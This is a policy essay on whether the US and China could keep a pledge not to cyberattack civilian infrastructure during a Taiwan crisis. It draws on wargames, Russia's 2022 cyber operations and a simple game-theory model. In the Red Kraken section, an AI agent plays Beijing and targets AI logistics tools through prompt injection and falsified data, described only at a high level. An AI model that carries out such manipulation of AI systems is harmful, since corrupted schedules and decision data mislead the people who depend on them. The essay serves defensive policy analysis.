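If a pledge applies only in peacetime, the two governments need to agree on when peacetime ends, and in a Taiwan crisis they probably wouldn't. Beijing calls Taiwan China's "internal affair", as a Foreign Ministry spokesman repeated in March (AFP, *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, US intel report*, 2026). It could therefore describe a blockade as domestic law enforcement and an American attempt to break it as the first act of war. Washington could say that the blockade had ended the peace. Each government would then have an excuse to drop the pledge.

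This uncertain period could last a long time. In a 2024 exercise described by FDD (2024), a Washington think tank, Chinese military drills isolated Taiwan for months while hackers disrupted its communications, energy and banks. A CSIS study reposted by The Republic of Agora used 21 games to explore a blockade. The mildest scenarios involved only non-military Chinese forces, and the United States attacked the Chinese mainland only at the highest level of the study's scale, a "wider war".

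Taiwan already faces constant hacking in peacetime. Its National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese intrusion attempts a day against its infrastructure in 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Such counts can include automated probes that achieve nothing, so they are better evidence of persistence than of damage. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, hackers hit government websites and screens in railway stations and 7-Eleven shops. Thorne and Haver report that the attackers were probably patriotic volunteers and did little harm.

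A pledge about American and Chinese infrastructure would not clearly cover any of this, and trying to include Taiwan would reopen the dispute over its status. It would also be hard to say when the cyberattacks turned into a war. The Chinese textbooks describe cyberwar as rising and falling in intensity, without a clear beginning or end.

The two governments could avoid some of this trouble by keeping the pledge in force until an event that both could see, such as American and Chinese armed forces openly attacking each other. China would then have to leave American ports alone while US ships sailed towards Taiwan, and the United States would have to leave Chinese ports alone while China's navy surrounded the island. Both militaries would dislike this, but a pledge that lapsed as soon as a crisis began would be of little use.

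### The Red Kraken game

On July 21, 2026, CSIS ran a simulated Taiwan crisis for members of two House committees, who played Washington. CSIS's *Red Kraken* is named after the AI agent that played Beijing, which the designers had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, set in summer 2027, a huge Chinese exercise effectively quarantined Taiwan while American intelligence detected preparations for attacks on US transport networks. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026), the players could not tell whether Beijing was applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade.

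Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, ship monitoring, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five were login credentials, misinformation, sensor data, logistics software and prompt injection, which means tricking an AI system into following malicious instructions. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

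The game had three moves:

1. The Americans spread their defences widely. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while trains and planes kept running.
2. The Americans protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with the software and IT companies that connect shippers, terminals and government customers.
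3. The Americans continued to defend many targets at once. Red Kraken went after undefended AI tools that forecast demand and schedule cargo, and tried to corrupt the data behind the military's decisions.

The last move is a reason for a ban on disrupting transport to cover false data too. A port with working cranes may still send ammunition to the wrong place if someone has falsified its schedules.

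The game is much weaker evidence of what China would do. The designers' rules determined who won each target, so the three-to-five-day delay at ports is an assumption, not a measurement. The agent had learned from past Chinese attacks, and its moves don't show whether Xi would risk a war with the United States. The Americans only defended, so the game did not test whether they would hack China first. Neither side had a pledge to keep or break. CSIS also used the results to urge Congress to fund more games of this kind.

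### How players have behaved in other crises

American players held back more in older games. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* compares six exercises that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to hack the enemy, and often said they feared escalation. In all six, the American side chose not to retaliate for large cyberattacks, even though the organisers had told them who was responsible.

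The remaining game went differently because the leader of the American team took great risks, launching early cyberattacks against domestic and military targets and then a large conventional offensive.

These games are moderate evidence that American officials were cautious about cyberattacks before 2018, when the Pentagon adopted a more aggressive doctrine. They provide little evidence about Chinese leaders. Caution may also depend on officials having time to think. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* found in more recent exercises that American policymakers had no coherent framework for handling a deadly cyberattack.

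A crisis could also get worse before anyone attacks. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, points out that defenders search their networks harder in a crisis, so they are more likely to find intruders who have been there for years. The defenders' leaders might strike first because they cannot tell whether the intruders are spying or preparing an attack. Chinese military writers recognise that a cyberattack is hard to tell from the preparation for one, but they do not discuss how this could cause escalation. Buchanan and Cunningham found no evidence that China had carefully assessed the danger, though they also acknowledge that researchers have not found a real case of escalation happening in this way.

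### What Russia did in 2022

Russian hackers disabled Viasat's satellite modems about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine. A peacetime pledge would technically still have applied, but a government that has already decided to invade its neighbour has little reason to keep one.

The attacks helped Russia less than expected. Rovner calls its performance disappointing and concludes that cyber operations are of limited use on their own. Russian missiles later did far more damage to Ukraine's power grid than Russian hackers had. It isn't clear what lesson Beijing has drawn. FPRI's *China's Cyber Playbook for the Indo-Pacific* (2025) says the war led Chinese strategists to give more priority to wartime cyber operations. They may think that Russia carried out its cyberattacks badly.

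Russia also held back against the United States. Although Washington armed Ukraine, Russia is not known to have caused a blackout in an American city. The overflowing water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, was minor by comparison. Russia was bolder in Europe. The U.S. Intelligence Community cites a November 2025 railway explosion in Poland as an example of Russian sabotage against Ukraine's supporters.

This is some evidence that a nuclear power at war may spare the infrastructure of another nuclear power that is only sending weapons. It would be less reassuring if American forces were on their way to fight. The main reason China might attack American ports is to stop an American fleet, which Russia never had to do.

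### Why a crisis makes cheating more attractive

In a simple model from game theory, each government decides once a year whether to keep the pledge. Mutual restraint is worth R a year to each government. A government that cheats while the other keeps its promise gets T that year. Once the pledge has broken down, each gets only P a year. A benefit next year is worth δ times the same benefit now, or 90 percent as much if δ = 0.9. The victim detects the cheating and correctly identifies the cheater with probability p, in which case the pledge ends permanently.

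Let T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. At δ = 0.9, restraint every year is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 30. A government that cheats once gets 5 immediately. From the next year on, its future is worth 10 if the other side caught it and 30 if not. Its total is therefore 5 + 0.9 × (10p + 30(1 − p)), which simplifies to 32 − 18p. Cheating stops paying once p reaches about 11 percent. In general, restraint holds if:

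p ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

| Situation | T | δ | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm relations | 5 | 0.9 | 11% |
| More to gain from cheating | 9 | 0.9 | 33% |
| Less concern for the future | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Both | 9 | 0.5 | Impossible (the formula gives 300%) |

A Taiwan crisis could easily produce the conditions in the last row. Delaying an American fleet for a week might be worth more to Beijing than anything it could gain by hacking in a normal year, and a leader who expects to win or lose Taiwan within a month may not care much about next year. If he also thinks that war is certain, he will expect the pledge to collapse whatever he does, so keeping it would gain him almost nothing. Better detection can't remove these reasons to break the pledge.

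A larger penalty could help in less extreme cases. If the cheater also lost a trade deal after a breakdown, so that P fell to −1, the threshold at δ = 0.5 and T = 5 would drop from 100 to 50 percent.

The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. It assumes that both governments have the same payoffs, know what they are, and learn about any cheating before their next decision. It also assumes that neither government falsely accuses the other. If there were a 5 percent chance each year that a false accusation would end the pledge, two governments that never cheated would have only about a 60 percent chance of keeping it for ten years. They could reduce that risk by suspending the pledge for a fixed period after an accusation instead of abandoning it, but the milder punishment would also deter cheating less.

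### Which designs might last longer?

Under a no-first-use rule, neither government would be the first to disrupt the other's civilian infrastructure. Each could keep the ability to retaliate, so the militaries would give up less than under a complete ban. The idea should be familiar in Beijing, which has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first. Levite and Lyu proposed something similar for cyberattacks in a crisis. But the rule conflicts with the textbooks' advice to strike first, and after a blackout of unknown origin, each side could accuse the other of attacking first. The two governments would also have to agree on whether bombing a power station counts as first use. If it didn't, the victim of a missile strike could not respond by hacking without breaking the pledge.

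A promise to protect hospitals and water even in war would be easier to keep. It would add a direct commitment on top of the protections in the laws of war, and neither military would gain much by breaking it. In the model, if cheating were worth only 3.2 a year instead of 5, a 10 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter it even at δ = 0.5. But the promise would also do less good, because hospitals and water pumps need electricity, and an attack on the grid could shut them down once their backup generators ran out of fuel. To prevent this, the two governments would have to forbid attacks on the power lines that serve hospitals and water pumps, or at least require an attacker to restore those lines first.

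Withdrawing hackers from each other's networks before a crisis would do the most to prevent attacks, because a leader can't quickly use access that no longer exists. Lewis estimates that a tailored attack usually takes a few months to develop, and Buchanan and Cunningham think that starting after a crisis has begun is almost certainly too late. Nervous defenders would also find fewer intrusions left over from before the crisis. But neither side could check that the other had left, and AI agents could shorten the time needed to regain access.

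The best combination would probably be a no-first-use rule that lasts until American and Chinese forces are openly fighting, and a promise not to launch cyberattacks on hospitals and water systems even during the war. A wider wartime ban on cyberattacks could encourage the two sides to bomb infrastructure instead.

Withdrawal could begin with hospitals and small waterworks, where hackers have the least military reason to stay. Getting Volt Typhoon out of ports and power companies would be much harder. At the Geneva meeting in December 2024, Chinese officials reportedly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Beijing might therefore ask for a concession on Taiwan in return, which an American president would find very difficult to give.
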